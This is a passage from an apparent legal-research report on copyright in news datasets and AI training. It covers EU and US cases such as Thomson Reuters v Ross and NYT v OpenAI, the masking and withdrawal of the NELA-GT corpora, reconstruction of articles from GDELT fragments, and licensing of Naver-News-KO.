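Publishers can object that the test lets chatbots take the facts readers come for. Like Company depends on visits, and someone who has got them all from Gemini has little reason to visit. Szpunar acknowledges the fear that summaries will replace articles but replies that the right was never meant to give publishers control of the news itself. This reply leaves publishers with very little protection for short items, because a list of a story's four facts can replace it completely without borrowing any expression. But newspapers have always been free to restate each other's facts, and a rule against it would also apply to researchers who extract events from news.

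Schrepel objects to Szpunar's claim that publishers have a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their articles. A publisher that blocks Google's bots risks losing search traffic, while Google can base its answer on another publisher's report. Szpunar himself relies on the risk of lost traffic when he rejects implied consent. Schrepel adds that five competition authorities have examined this market since 2020, and the opinion cites none of them. The best reply is that unequal bargaining power is a matter for competition law, and Szpunar says that intellectual property law can deal with only a small part of AI's consequences. That reply defends his reading of Article 15, but not his claim about bargaining strength.

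In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) side with developers, arguing that training encodes patterns and is not reproduction. Szpunar disagrees because developers copy works in the process, but his reading of Article 4 gives developers most of what they want, except that rightsholders can still opt out.

Google also argued that its chatbot generates new text word by word. Hong, who covered the hearing for Courthouse News, reports that a judge asked whether Google accepted the risk that a model memorises text. Its lawyer conceded that memorisation cannot be completely ruled out in statistical systems, but said there was no evidence that Gemini had reproduced specific articles. Szpunar's test compares the answer with the article, so the method of generation matters little. A research group that publishes a model's summaries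 should expect the same comparison.

The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, by a group of copyright scholars, warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals offer AI as a service, while creators still lack a say or a fair share of the revenue. Szpunar's approach partly addresses this concern, since it requires no licence for training unless the owner has opted out, but it does not ensure that reporters are paid.

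## Thomson Reuters v Ross and New York Times v OpenAI: fair use in the United States

The United States has no statutory exception for text and data mining like the German one that protected LAION. A US university that copies news articles to analyse them needs permission or the defence of fair use, which section 107 of the Copyright Act sets out. The section mentions research, teaching and news reporting as examples of purposes that may be fair, but a research purpose does not settle the matter. Courts weigh four factors:

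1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for non-profit education. Courts also ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose or adds something new instead of replacing the original.
2. The nature of the copied work. Users have more freedom with published factual writing than with fiction or unpublished work.
3. The amount taken, and how important that part was to the whole.
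4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value. This can include licence fees that the owner already collects or could reasonably expect to collect.

The statute mentions non-profit purposes only under the first factor, so a non-commercial project can win on that point and still lose the case. In 2024 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, accepted that the Internet Archive's lending of scanned books was non-commercial but ruled for the publishers because the scans replaced their e-books. In 1994 the same court ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles for their research, partly because publishers already sold photocopying permissions through a clearing house.

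Whoever relies on fair use has to prove it. A university usually learns whether its copying was fair only if an owner sues.

### Thomson Reuters v Ross: questions written from headnotes

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, became the first US appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a subscription database of court opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which state the points of law that each opinion decides. The editors try to keep each headnote under 800 characters.

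Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded the start-up Ross Intelligence. According to the court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), Ross built a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from about ten million court opinions. The search engine did not generate text of its own.

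Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write roughly 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the writers graded great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that the questions closely resembled, even though the questions differed in wording from the court opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared them one by one and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of the headnotes had been copied.

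Many question-answering datasets are made the same way, but from news articles instead of headnotes. The hypothetical group that has a model write two questions about each of its 20,000 articles uses much the same method. A question about the council's vote asks only for a fact, but rewording the reporter's sentence about the inspector in the rain as a question is closer to what Ross's contractor did.

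### How the court weighed the factors

Ross argued first that the headnotes were too close to the public judicial opinions for copyright to protect them. The judges disagreed because the editors had chosen which point each headnote would cover, which facts to include and how to phrase them. Judge Montgomery-Reeves found the "requisite minimal 'creative spark'" in those choices, as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). The court did not decide whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words verbatim would qualify for protection.

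Authors Alliance, a non-profit that supports wide access to authors' work, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine under which a plain sentence about a council vote gets little or no protection because there are few ways to word it. The objection has some force, since an editor has little choice in how to state a legal rule accurately in one sentence. A reporter has more choice in how to summarise a council meeting, so the argument for merger would be weaker for a news dataset than it was for the headnotes.

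The appeal judges agreed with Bibas's result on fair use but not with his view of every factor. The table compares his 2025 ruling, as summarised in Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, with the appeal ruling, as described in Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026).

| Factor | Trial court, 2025 | Third Circuit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |
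| Nature of the work | Ross | Ross, slightly |
| Amount taken | Ross | Thomson Reuters |
| Market effect | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |

On the first factor, Ross mainly argued that it used the headnotes only in training and that its customers never saw them. The court accepted that this "arguably" made a slight difference, but it looked at what the training was for. Westlaw uses headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that does the same. The judges called the use "minimally transformative, at best". According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Ross had conceded at the June hearing that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user.

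Ross also relied on cases that allowed software companies to copy code because they needed to make programs work together. The court replied that Ross could have written its questions from ten million free opinions, and used the headnotes because that was easier. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the judges wrote. This matters for researchers because convenience is a common reason for including full articles in a dataset when links or the group's own annotations would be enough.

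The second factor leaned slightly towards Ross because the headnotes were published and largely factual. News articles share both features, so a university would probably win this factor too, though it seldom decides a case.

On the third factor, Ross pointed out that it had taken less than a tenth of one per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court treated each headnote as a complete work and asked whether Ross had taken more than it needed. By the same reasoning, a group that copies 20,000 whole articles from a newspaper's archive of two million has taken 20,000 complete works, not one per cent of a single work.

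According to Brinsa, the court decided the fourth fair use factor for Thomson Reuters because Ross meant its product to take Westlaw's place. Ross had advertised its service against Westlaw at a similar price, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

The judges also discussed how Ross tried to get into Westlaw. Ross used an investor's login after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee posed as a solo lawyer when asking about an account, and another used a student account without revealing the connection to a competitor. The court said this conduct counted against Ross, to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use. A research group should therefore keep a record of how it obtained its articles. It also should not count on blaming a contractor for copying, since Ross did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for what LegalEase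 copied.

### How far the Ross ruling reaches

Whether lost licence fees count as market harm remains uncertain. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, in a passage that Sag (2025) quotes critically. His reasoning would help any newspaper that sells training licences or says it might. But the Third Circuit's finding, as Brinsa reports it, that Ross threatened to replace Westlaw is enough to decide the fourth factor without a licensing market, so a publisher claiming lost training fees has better support in Bibas's ruling.

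Authors Alliance attributes the ruling to the whole panel (Judges Restrepo, Montgomery-Reeves and Bove) and mentions no dissent. Ross has 90 days from the judgment, until 28 December 2026, to ask the Supreme Court for review, unless a request for rehearing or an extension moves the deadline. The Third Circuit decided only whether the headnotes were original and whether the use was fair, so the rest of the lawsuit is still before the trial court.

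The opinion calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" about a direct competitor and notes that Ross's system was not generative, although TechSpot's headline suggested a ruling against AI training on editorial work in general. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed these points, but that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in other cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, argues that the decision should worry those defendants. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, had filed a brief supporting Ross with the American Library Association, the Association of Research Libraries and the Internet Archive, so research libraries apparently thought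 that the case could affect them.

A university that trains a classifier to detect propaganda is in a very different position from Ross, because it does not sell news and its classifier cannot replace a newspaper. A university spin-off that uses newspaper articles to build a paid news summary service resembles Ross much more closely.

### Bartz v Anthropic and Kadrey v Meta

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco reached different results from Bibas in cases about generative models and books. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the company's Claude models on books was exceedingly transformative and a fair use. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave its users infringing copies of their books. Alsup also held that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and destroy the originals, partly because it did not redistribute the scans.

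He refused to excuse Anthropic's downloading of more than seven million books from pirate libraries to build a permanent collection. Later using some of them for training did not make the downloading fair. Anthropic agreed to settle that claim for $1.5 billion, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The distinction also applies to news, since a group that gets articles from leaked or pirated copies is in a weaker position than one that used its library's subscription.

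In *Kadrey v Meta*, decided two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found the training highly transformative. He ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors had produced almost no evidence of harm to the market for their books. But he thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, because a model can flood a market with competing works even if it copies no sentences from the originals, an argument known as market dilution. He left undecided a separate claim that Meta had distributed books while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

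Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the argument that authors are harmed whenever a developer does not pay for a training licence, because authors lose those fees only if the law requires a licence, which is the question before the court. Bibas had counted a potential market for training data, so trial courts are divided on this point. The cases are easier to reconcile on whether the copying produced a substitute for the original. Ross used Westlaw's text to compete with Westlaw, whereas Alsup and Chhabria saw no proof that the models had replaced the plaintiffs' books.

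### New York Times v OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT and that the models could reproduce some of them nearly word for word. Its case is now part of a group of lawsuits by newspapers, authors and other publishers before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In April 2025 Stein let the main infringement claims go ahead.

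The Times argues that OpenAI's products replace its journalism, and that Stein should follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit instead of recent lower-court rulings, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The Second Circuit's *Texaco* ruling helps the Times because it counted lost licence fees against the user, but the same court's rulings on library scanning are among the strongest authorities for OpenAI.

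On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI, which the court does not have to follow. It appears to be the first time the US government has taken a position in the AI training cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The department argues that training language models on copyrighted text is fair use and that a contrary ruling would harm innovation and national security. It also argues that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences, and that the fees would mostly go to established media companies because they have published the most text (statement published in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit*, 2026).

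The department also attacks Chhabria's reasoning about market harm, calling his application of the fourth factor "deeply flawed", according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026). Ross drew the Third Circuit's attention to the statement. Thomson Reuters replied that it did not help Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The court ruled against Ross four weeks after the department filed the statement.

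The statement gives little support to a university that publishes a corpus. The department describes three stages, collecting the works, training the model and letting users query it, and says that each may raise separate questions. The statement covers only copying for training. Sag notes that the department's argument depends on separating training from any infringing text that a model later produces. A downloadable file of articles resembles infringing output more than training, because people receive the articles themselves.

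Stein had not ruled on fair use by 30 October 2026, the last date in OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. OpenAI reports that he dismissed some claims in August. It also reports that the court granted its motion in October over a study with undisclosed funding from the plaintiffs' lawyers, and that the plaintiffs withdrew the study. These are side issues to fair use, and OpenAI chose which ones to list.

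### From private copies to search results

A research group can learn more about publishing a corpus from older cases on search engines and media monitoring, in which the defendants copied entire works and then showed people parts of them.

In *Authors Guild v HathiTrust* (2014), universities had pooled digital copies of more than ten million books that Google had scanned from their libraries. The public could search for a word and see which pages it appeared on and how often, but could not read any of the text. The Second Circuit held that this was fair use. It found the search function highly transformative because searching for words serves a different purpose from reading the books, and it accepted that the universities needed complete copies to make the full text searchable. The plaintiffs argued that they could have sold licences for searching, but the court held that lost licence fees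 count only where the new use substitutes for the original.

*Authors Guild v Google* (2015) went further, because Google Books showed snippets of the text, each about an eighth of a page. The Second Circuit also allowed this, but only after closely examining Google's precautions. A search showed at most three snippets from a book, repeating the search brought up the same ones, and Google permanently blocked one snippet on each page and one whole page in ten, so even a determined searcher could not assemble a usable copy. The court added that a snippet may satisfy someone who only wants a date from a biography, but the author's copyright does not cover that date. For a news corpus, this is the strongest American authority for publishing facts drawn from articles.

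News companies won the next two cases. *Associated Press v Meltwater* (2013) was about a service that scanned news sites for its clients' search terms. For each matching article, it sent them the headline, up to 300 characters from the opening, a sentence containing the search term, and a link. Judge Denise Cote in Manhattan rejected fair use. The opening of a news story is its most valuable part, and the excerpts contained between 4.5% and 61% of each article in dispute. Clients rarely clicked the links, and rival services paid the Associated Press for similar excerpts. The parties settled before an appeals court could rule, so the judgment does not bind other judges.

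*Fox News v TVEyes* (2018) binds courts in New York. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels and let paying subscribers search the transcripts, then watch, save and share clips of up to ten minutes. Fox challenged only the clips, not the search. The Second Circuit accepted that helping people find a clip in a mass of broadcasts was somewhat transformative. But most news segments are shorter than ten minutes, so viewers could see practically everything they wanted from Fox without paying Fox. That cost Fox licence fees from companies like TVEyes.

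Under these cases, universities and companies may copy whole works to search them, and may show small pieces with safeguards. Fair use is harder to claim when recipients get enough of the work that they don't need the original. Commercial motives also counted against Meltwater and TVEyes, which both charged for access, but Google won even though it made money too.

### Posting full articles, extracts or links

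No reported US judgment concerns a university or research group that published a news dataset. Lawyers therefore have to argue from cases about lawbooks, television clips and websites, and they can reach different conclusions.

A list of links to the newspapers' own pages, with dates and the group's labels, is the safest release. A link does not copy the article, so the group seldom needs to rely on fair use to publish it, though it still needs fair use for its private copies. Publishing word counts or numerical scores for each article is nearly as safe, because they describe the text without letting anyone read it. The argument from *HathiTrust* fits them well.

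The fair use case for publishing extracts depends on which text the group selects. A dataset with the headline and first 300 characters of each article copies nearly the same material as Meltwater did. A university can argue that it charges nothing and does not serve clients who would otherwise pay for press monitoring, but it would do better to publish only the sentence an annotator needs, wherever it appears in the article. It should also check how much of each article it publishes in total. Google kept users from reconstructing a book by blocking some pages, whereas a file with a different extract for each of ten questions may contain most of a short article.

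Full articles are the hardest material to defend as fair use. In 2000 a federal court in California held that users of the website Free Republic infringed copyright by posting complete stories from the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Washington Post*, even though they did so to comment on them. Readers could get the stories without visiting the newspapers' websites, and the users could have posted links or summaries instead. A researcher who posts articles so that others can check the labels faces the same objections.

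A university's best argument starts with a 2011 Nevada ruling that a non-profit organisation made fair use of a newspaper article by posting all of it on its website, because its purpose was educational and the plaintiff had not shown any harm to the market. The plaintiff, Righthaven, acquired newspaper copyrights in order to sue and did not sell news itself, so the ruling is easy to distinguish from a case brought by a news publisher. The Third Circuit gave more recent support in April 2026, when it declined to stop UpCodes from publishing complete technical standards that governments had written into building codes. Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* explains that the company posts only versions that have become law. According to Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*, the trial judge had found the evidence of market harm equivocal at best,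 and the appeal judges affirmed the decision. So copying an entire work can be fair if the new purpose needs all of it and the owner cannot show a loss.

A university would also argue that its users process the articles with software rather than read them. Other researchers cannot reproduce a study of wording from a list of dead links, and an article about a 2014 council vote may have no buyers. The university could release the file only to approved researchers who agree not to republish it, which would be closer to the security precautions in *HathiTrust*. These are respectable arguments, particularly for old articles from small publishers that offer no licence.

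The publisher's reply is stronger when the file is openly downloadable. *UpCodes* depended on the public's need to read the law, and nobody has a comparable need for a newspaper's exact wording. Sterne Kessler also attributes the result to the owner's failure to prove that UpCodes had taken its customers. Newspapers and agencies do sell archives, excerpts and training data, and universities have long been able to buy some news corpora under licence. Under the fourth factor, courts also consider what would happen if everybody did the same. One university's file may cost a newspaper little, but if every university posted its collection, few people would need to pay for the archive. The publisher would probably also emphasise the sentence from *Ross* about ease, since the university could have shared links instead.

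A court would therefore probably reject a fair use defence for an open file of 20,000 recent articles from newspapers that sell their archives. The outcome is much less certain for older articles shared only with researchers who need to check a result, and it may depend on whether the publisher already offers a research licence.

If a court rejects a fair use defence, the damages depend partly on who the infringer is. For works registered in time, the statute allows damages of $750 to $30,000 per infringed work without proof of loss, and more for wilful infringement. If each of the 20,000 articles counted as a separate work, the minimum would be $15 million, although a court may count articles registered together as one. State universities are largely immune from damages in federal court, but a judge can still order their staff to stop. Private universities have a narrower protection. The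 court must waive statutory damages if staff of a non-profit educational institution reasonably believed that their use was fair, but the provision refers to infringement "by reproducing the work". A group that kept its articles on a private server could invoke it, but one that posted them for download could not be sure that it applies.

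## NELA-GT: news articles published with words removed, then withdrawn

The NELA-GT datasets contain most of the text of millions of news articles, with some words replaced by an @ sign so that people would not use the files to read the news. Harvard Dataverse, the research repository that hosted the files, has since withdrawn them.

### What the datasets held

NELA is short for News Landscape, and GT refers to the "ground truth" ratings of each outlet's reliability. *Sampling the News Producers* (Horne, Khedr and Adalı) describes the first corpus, which had over 136,000 articles from 92 sources. *NELA-GT-2018* (Nørregaard, Horne and Adali, 2019) describes a later edition with 713,000 articles from 194 outlets, including conspiracy sites as well as mainstream newspapers. *NELA-GT-2019* (2020) covers 1.12 million articles from 260 sources, and *NELA-GT-2020* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2021)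 covers nearly 1.8 million from 519.

*NELA-GT-2022* (Gruppi, Horne and Adali, 2022) describes the last edition, which held 1,778,361 articles from 361 outlets. A script checked each outlet's feed for new articles twice a day. For each article, the dataset gave the headline, body text, date, web address and, where known, the author. It also included 346,283 tweets embedded in the outlets' pages. The reliability ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website, and covered 337 of the outlets. Each rating applies to a whole outlet, so a careful article and a false one from the same outlet carry the same label.

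Researchers used the series mainly to train and test software that detects misinformation. The compilers also intended it for studies of how outlets cover an event. For the 2022 edition, they prepared subsets on the war in Ukraine and the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*. The largest later project built on the series was misinfo-general, which tests whether a detector trained on some years, topics or publishers works on others.

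### The masking rule

From the 2019 edition onwards, the compilers masked part of each article because the text might be under copyright. They replaced seven tokens (here, roughly words) in every 100 in articles of more than 200 tokens, and five consecutive tokens in every 20 in shorter articles.

The rule removes a much larger share of short articles than of long ones. A 700-token article has seven blocks of 100 tokens and loses seven tokens from each, or 49 in all, which leaves 93% of the text. A 160-token article has eight blocks of 20 and loses five from each, or 40 in all, which leaves 75%. A 180-token article loses 45 tokens, almost as many as the 700-token one.

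A 20-token passage about the imaginary bridge might read "The council voted 7–2 on Tuesday to close the bridge after an inspector @ @ @ @ @ eastern support." The missing words could be "found deep cracks in its", but readers can still follow the story without them.

Gruppi and colleagues said they wanted to make it "unlikely that a user will read NELA-GT to consume news" while keeping most of the content useful for analysis. They accepted that some people might still do so.

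### What masking costs research

Masking has little effect on studies that count words over thousands of articles, such as comparisons of how often reliable and unreliable outlets write about abortion. It affects keyword searches slightly more, because a name that appears only once in an article has about a 7% chance of being masked if the article is long and a 25% chance if it is short.

The missing words most affect work on whole sentences. If the gaps fall at the same point in each block, every run of sixteen or more words in a short article contains a gap. For long articles, the damage depends on whether the seven removed tokens are consecutive. The 2022 paper states that the five are, but doesn't specify this for the seven. If the seven are consecutive, about a quarter of 20-word sentences lose at least one word, and if they are spread evenly, every such sentence does.

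The corpus is a poor source for extracting claims, attributing quotations or writing questions with exact answers, because a missing word may be the "not" in a denial, the number of deaths or the name of the person quoted. The @ signs that mask the missing words are over three times as dense in short articles as in long ones, so a classifier may end up predicting unreliability from article length. The 2018 edition has no masks, which creates a similarly misleading difference when comparing years.

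### The withdrawal and misinfo-general

Harvard Dataverse calls a withdrawn dataset "deaccessioned". On Hugging Face's page for *NELA-GT-2022*, a student commented that the dataset's address showed only a deaccession notice with no explanation, and asked other users for the reason. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) also write in *misinfo-general*, their dataset's card on Hugging Face, that the NELA corpora "have since been de-accessioned", but they give no date or reason. The last edition runs to 31 December 2022, so it was withdrawn in 2023 or later.

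Nothing in the record confirms that copyright was the reason for the removal, though it is an obvious possibility. A website's terms, Twitter's rules on republishing tweets or a change of mind by the compilers could also explain it. By contrast, Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* notice about another dataset names the complainant, The New York Times, which had sent a takedown request under US copyright law. Hugging Face invited the dataset's authors to say whether they would remove the material or file a counter-notice.

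The NELA corpora carried a CC0 dedication when the misinfo-general team downloaded them. CC0 is a Creative Commons tool that people use to give up their own copyright in a work, so the dedication did not cover the newspapers' text. The same is true of any licence label on such a dataset.

Verhoeven and colleagues combined the six corpora, which together contained 7.24 million articles, and removed duplicates and poor-quality text, leaving 4.16 million articles from 488 publishers. Their version masks more than NELA did, with one marker for text hidden for copyright reasons and three others for Twitter handles, web addresses and references to the outlet that published the article. Masking the outlet references makes it harder for a detector to score well by recognising the publisher's name.

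Applicants have to log in, share their contact details and accept the conditions, and the team decided to review requests itself, at least initially. The team asks users not to train publicly accessible language models on the articles, many of which contain hate speech or false claims, and recommends against openly sharing models made from the data. These conditions are mostly meant to prevent misuse of harmful text, but they also keep out casual readers.

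The card lists two different licences. The first, CC BY-NC-ND, forbids sharing adapted versions, and the second, CC BY-NC-SA, allows it under the same licence. Both bar commercial use. A careful user would follow the stricter one or ask the team.

According to *misinfo-general* (2024), a University of Amsterdam catalogue record, the team also deposited the dataset at Harvard Dataverse, the repository that had held the originals. The accompanying article, *Yesterday's News* (2026), appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in July 2026.

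### Repeating earlier studies

Anyone who wants to check a detector trained on NELA-GT-2020 can no longer download the file that the original paper cites. A colleague may have kept a copy, but would need a separate justification to share it.

Misinfo-general is only a partial replacement, because it leaves out over 40% of the original articles and masks more of the text in the rest. It uses Media Bias/Fact Check's publisher ratings as of September 2024, and those ratings sometimes change. If a detector scores 85% on the new files and 91% in the old paper, the gap may come from the missing articles, the extra masking or changed labels, and a later researcher cannot easily tell which.

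Without an explanation, people who already hold the data also can't tell whether to delete their copies. They might do so if a publisher had complained, but would have no reason to if the compilers only wanted to stop hosting old files. Compilers could help them decide by posting a dated notice of why they withdrew a dataset and whether existing users should stop using it.

### Rebuilding articles from published fragments

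Another way to publish altered text, besides masking, is to release short word sequences without the full article. GDELT, an open project that monitors news worldwide, does this in its Web News NGrams dataset, which dates back to January 2020. Each record contains one word, up to seven words on either side, the article's web address and the tenth of the article in which the word appears.

Fronzetti Colladon and Vestrelli (2025), in *Free Access to World News*, showed that software can rejoin these fragments into articles. Their program collects all the fragments with the same web address and starts with the earliest. It then repeatedly finds the fragment whose words overlap most with the beginning or end of the text so far and adds its new words, until no remaining fragment overlaps. The position marker stops the program from attaching a closing paragraph to an opening one.

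They tested it on 2,211 articles from December 2023, comparing the rebuilt texts with copies from a commercial news database. The articles came from the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg, CNN and PR Newswire, a press release distributor that supplied 900 of the articles. GDELT held over 3.6 million fragments of these articles, or about 1,600 per article.

| Pairs compared | Character-based similarity | Word-sequence similarity |
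|---|---|---|
| All matched pairs | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Sharing over 60% of their words | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sharing over 80% of their words | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The headline figure of 95% comes from the last row. Fronzetti Colladon and Vestrelli plausibly argue that low scores often reflect different versions of an article, such as an updated story or one that a paywall cut short. But the filter also removes articles for which GDELT's fragments were incomplete, so the figure measures how well the program orders the words when nearly all of them are there. Even the unfiltered result is enough to concern a publisher. The process also takes little computing power. On one processor core, the program rebuilt 6,842 Italian-language articles in just over an hour.

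The paper rates the legal transparency of this method "high" and that of web scraping "low". The rating is hard to defend because a rebuilt article contains the same protected expression as a scraped one, and GDELT cannot license text that belongs to newspapers. The rebuilt set includes articles from the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, which sell subscriptions, so a European researcher would struggle to show lawful access to them. Google Books won its case partly because its snippets could not be assembled into a usable copy, whereas GDELT's fragments overlap enough for a free program to reassemble the articles.

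The words masked in NELA are missing from the file, so reordering the text cannot restore them. But NELA and GDELT both give each article's web address, so their entries can be matched. For an article in both, the GDELT fragment centred on the word just before a gap may contain up to seven of the words after it, enough to fill even the longest gap the masking rule creates. The web address may also still lead to the original page.

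### What a language model can restore

Language models can fill many of the gaps without a second dataset. Some learn by predicting words hidden from a text, which is almost the same task. Given the passage about the bridge, a current model would probably suggest that the inspector "found cracks in the" support, which matches the reporter's meaning but not the wording. Names, figures and quotations are harder to guess, and a model may invent plausible ones. A researcher who repairs the corpus this way would be analysing some words that no reporter wrote.

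A model may also have memorised the missing words if the article was in its training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) studies this kind of recall for books. Models tend to memorise text that appears often in their training data, so they are much more likely to recall a news agency story reprinted by hundreds of websites than an article published once by a local paper.

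NELA's masking was meant to make the articles inconvenient to read. That may have been enough in 2019, but a downloader can now ask a chatbot to fill in the masked words.

Publishing numbers in place of words can carry a similar risk. *InvBERT* (2021) studies contextualised embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes for each word from the surrounding text, as a possible format for sharing protected works. They preserve much of what researchers need to classify texts or identify authors, and they seem hard to turn back into words, but the paper describes ways an attacker might try to reconstruct the original. A dataset with one such list for every word, in order, therefore needs more caution than one with a single score for each article.

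### What masking changes in law

Masking helps most with the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. Few people would cancel a newspaper subscription because they could read 2022 articles with words missing, and a university could point to the masks as evidence that it tried to avoid replacing the original. The misinfo-general card overstates the protection by saying that its masks "ensure" fair use, which only a court can decide.

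Masking helps little on the third factor, the amount taken. NELA-GT published about 93% of the text of each long article and 75% of each short one, a larger share than any excerpt in *Meltwater*. The masking rule also doesn't protect a story's opening more than the rest, although the *Meltwater* court gave the opening heavy weight.

The EU's text and data mining exceptions do not cover making the articles available, whole or masked. Even in short articles, NELA leaves runs of fifteen words intact, longer than the eleven-word extract that the EU's highest court considered protectable. Masking also does not excuse the full copies that the compilers made before masking.

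Removing many more words would strengthen the legal position but make the data useless for research, because researchers analysing a story need mostly the same words as readers following it.

*Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (2026), which concerns literary texts, starts from the position that sharing even part of a protected work is in principle forbidden. It proposes publishing the researchers' annotations in plain text alongside a hashed version of the work, in which a mathematical function has turned the words into codes. Someone who already has the text can run the same function on it and match the codes to see which annotation belongs to which word. The paper argues that this involves no reproduction or communication of the original to the public. That argument depends on the codes being irreversible in practice. A simple hash of each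 word would be reversible, because anyone could hash a whole dictionary and look up the matches.

The larger difficulty for news is that an article may have changed or disappeared, which is also a problem for lists of links. Hashed annotations are useless to anyone who cannot get the same version of the article.

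## Naver-News-KO, Infini-News and the New York Times Annotated Corpus: open, gated and licensed release

A research group can also release articles without masking parts of them, as NELA does, and control who receives them. Anyone can download Naver-News-KO, a collection of Korean news stories. Only approved researchers can get the text of Infini-News, which covers more than a billion articles. The New York Times Annotated Corpus went only to organisations that signed a contract.

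### An Apache label on newspaper text

In January 2023 Daekeun Kim, a doctoral student at Korea University, posted 27,400 articles on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. The articles came from Naver News, which gathers stories from many Korean outlets, and covered ten days in July 2022. By May 2026 users were downloading the collection about 33,000 times a month.

Each record in *Naver-News-KO* (Kim, 2026) contains an article's headline, full text, link and summary. The outlets' own staff wrote the summaries, so every record contains two texts that belong to a publisher. A quarter of the articles came from three news agencies, whose business is selling text to other media.

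Kim released the dataset under Apache 2.0, a software licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell the code. The paper limits that licence to the column layout, the division into training and test articles, and the statistics. Kim acknowledges that the outlets own the copyright in the articles, gives no warranty that they would authorise redistribution, and offers the dataset for non-commercial research only.

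These statements conflict because Apache 2.0 allows commercial use. The paper also describes the collection as "openly redistributable". A company that searches Hugging Face for Apache-licensed data will find Naver-News-KO. Before the paper appeared, the dataset's page gave only the column names and collection dates. At least two developers have published summarisation models trained on the dataset.

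The Apache 2.0 label doesn't give downloaders permission to copy the articles, because the licence defines the licensor as the copyright owner or someone the owner has authorised, and Kim is neither for the articles. The licence also disclaims any promise that the material is free of other people's rights, so a downloader who is sued has little prospect of recovering the loss from Kim.

Article 35-5 of Korea's Copyright Act is a general exception with four factors much like those of US fair use. Kim understates it by calling it a narrower clause and writing that Korean law does not recognise US-style fair use. Even so, a public file of complete articles would probably raise the same objection about market harm as in the United States.

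Kim recommends that anyone building on the dataset share either the links with a script that fetches the articles again, or only statistics and model outputs. The outputs, like any generated summary, need to be checked for close paraphrase, which isn't a problem with links, though links create other problems.

### Links and a download script

With the link-and-script method, a group publishes a list of web addresses, its own labels and a program. Each user runs the program, which fetches every page, extracts the article and attaches its label. Because the group does not distribute the articles, each user makes their own copy and needs their own legal basis for it.

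Two of the best-known datasets in automatic summarisation began as scripts. In 2015 researchers from DeepMind and Oxford released a script that built reading-comprehension questions from CNN and Daily Mail articles, and other researchers later adapted the material for summarisation. In 2018 a University of Edinburgh group released a similar script for XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Both scripts fetched archived copies of the articles from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, so that later edits and dead pages on the news sites would matter less.

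Fetching hundreds of thousands of pages is slow, and ready-made copies of both datasets soon appeared online. Releasing a script reduces what the original group distributes, but users can still post the finished text.

The Wayback Machine is also becoming less dependable for news. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that local outlets have joined The New York Times, The Guardian and USA Today Co. in blocking the Internet Archive. Those three feared that AI companies would take their articles from it. A group that compiles a list of news links today may find that many have no archived copy.

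All of Naver-News-KO's links lead to one website, so the whole dataset could become unusable at once if Naver changed its web addresses or removed old stories.

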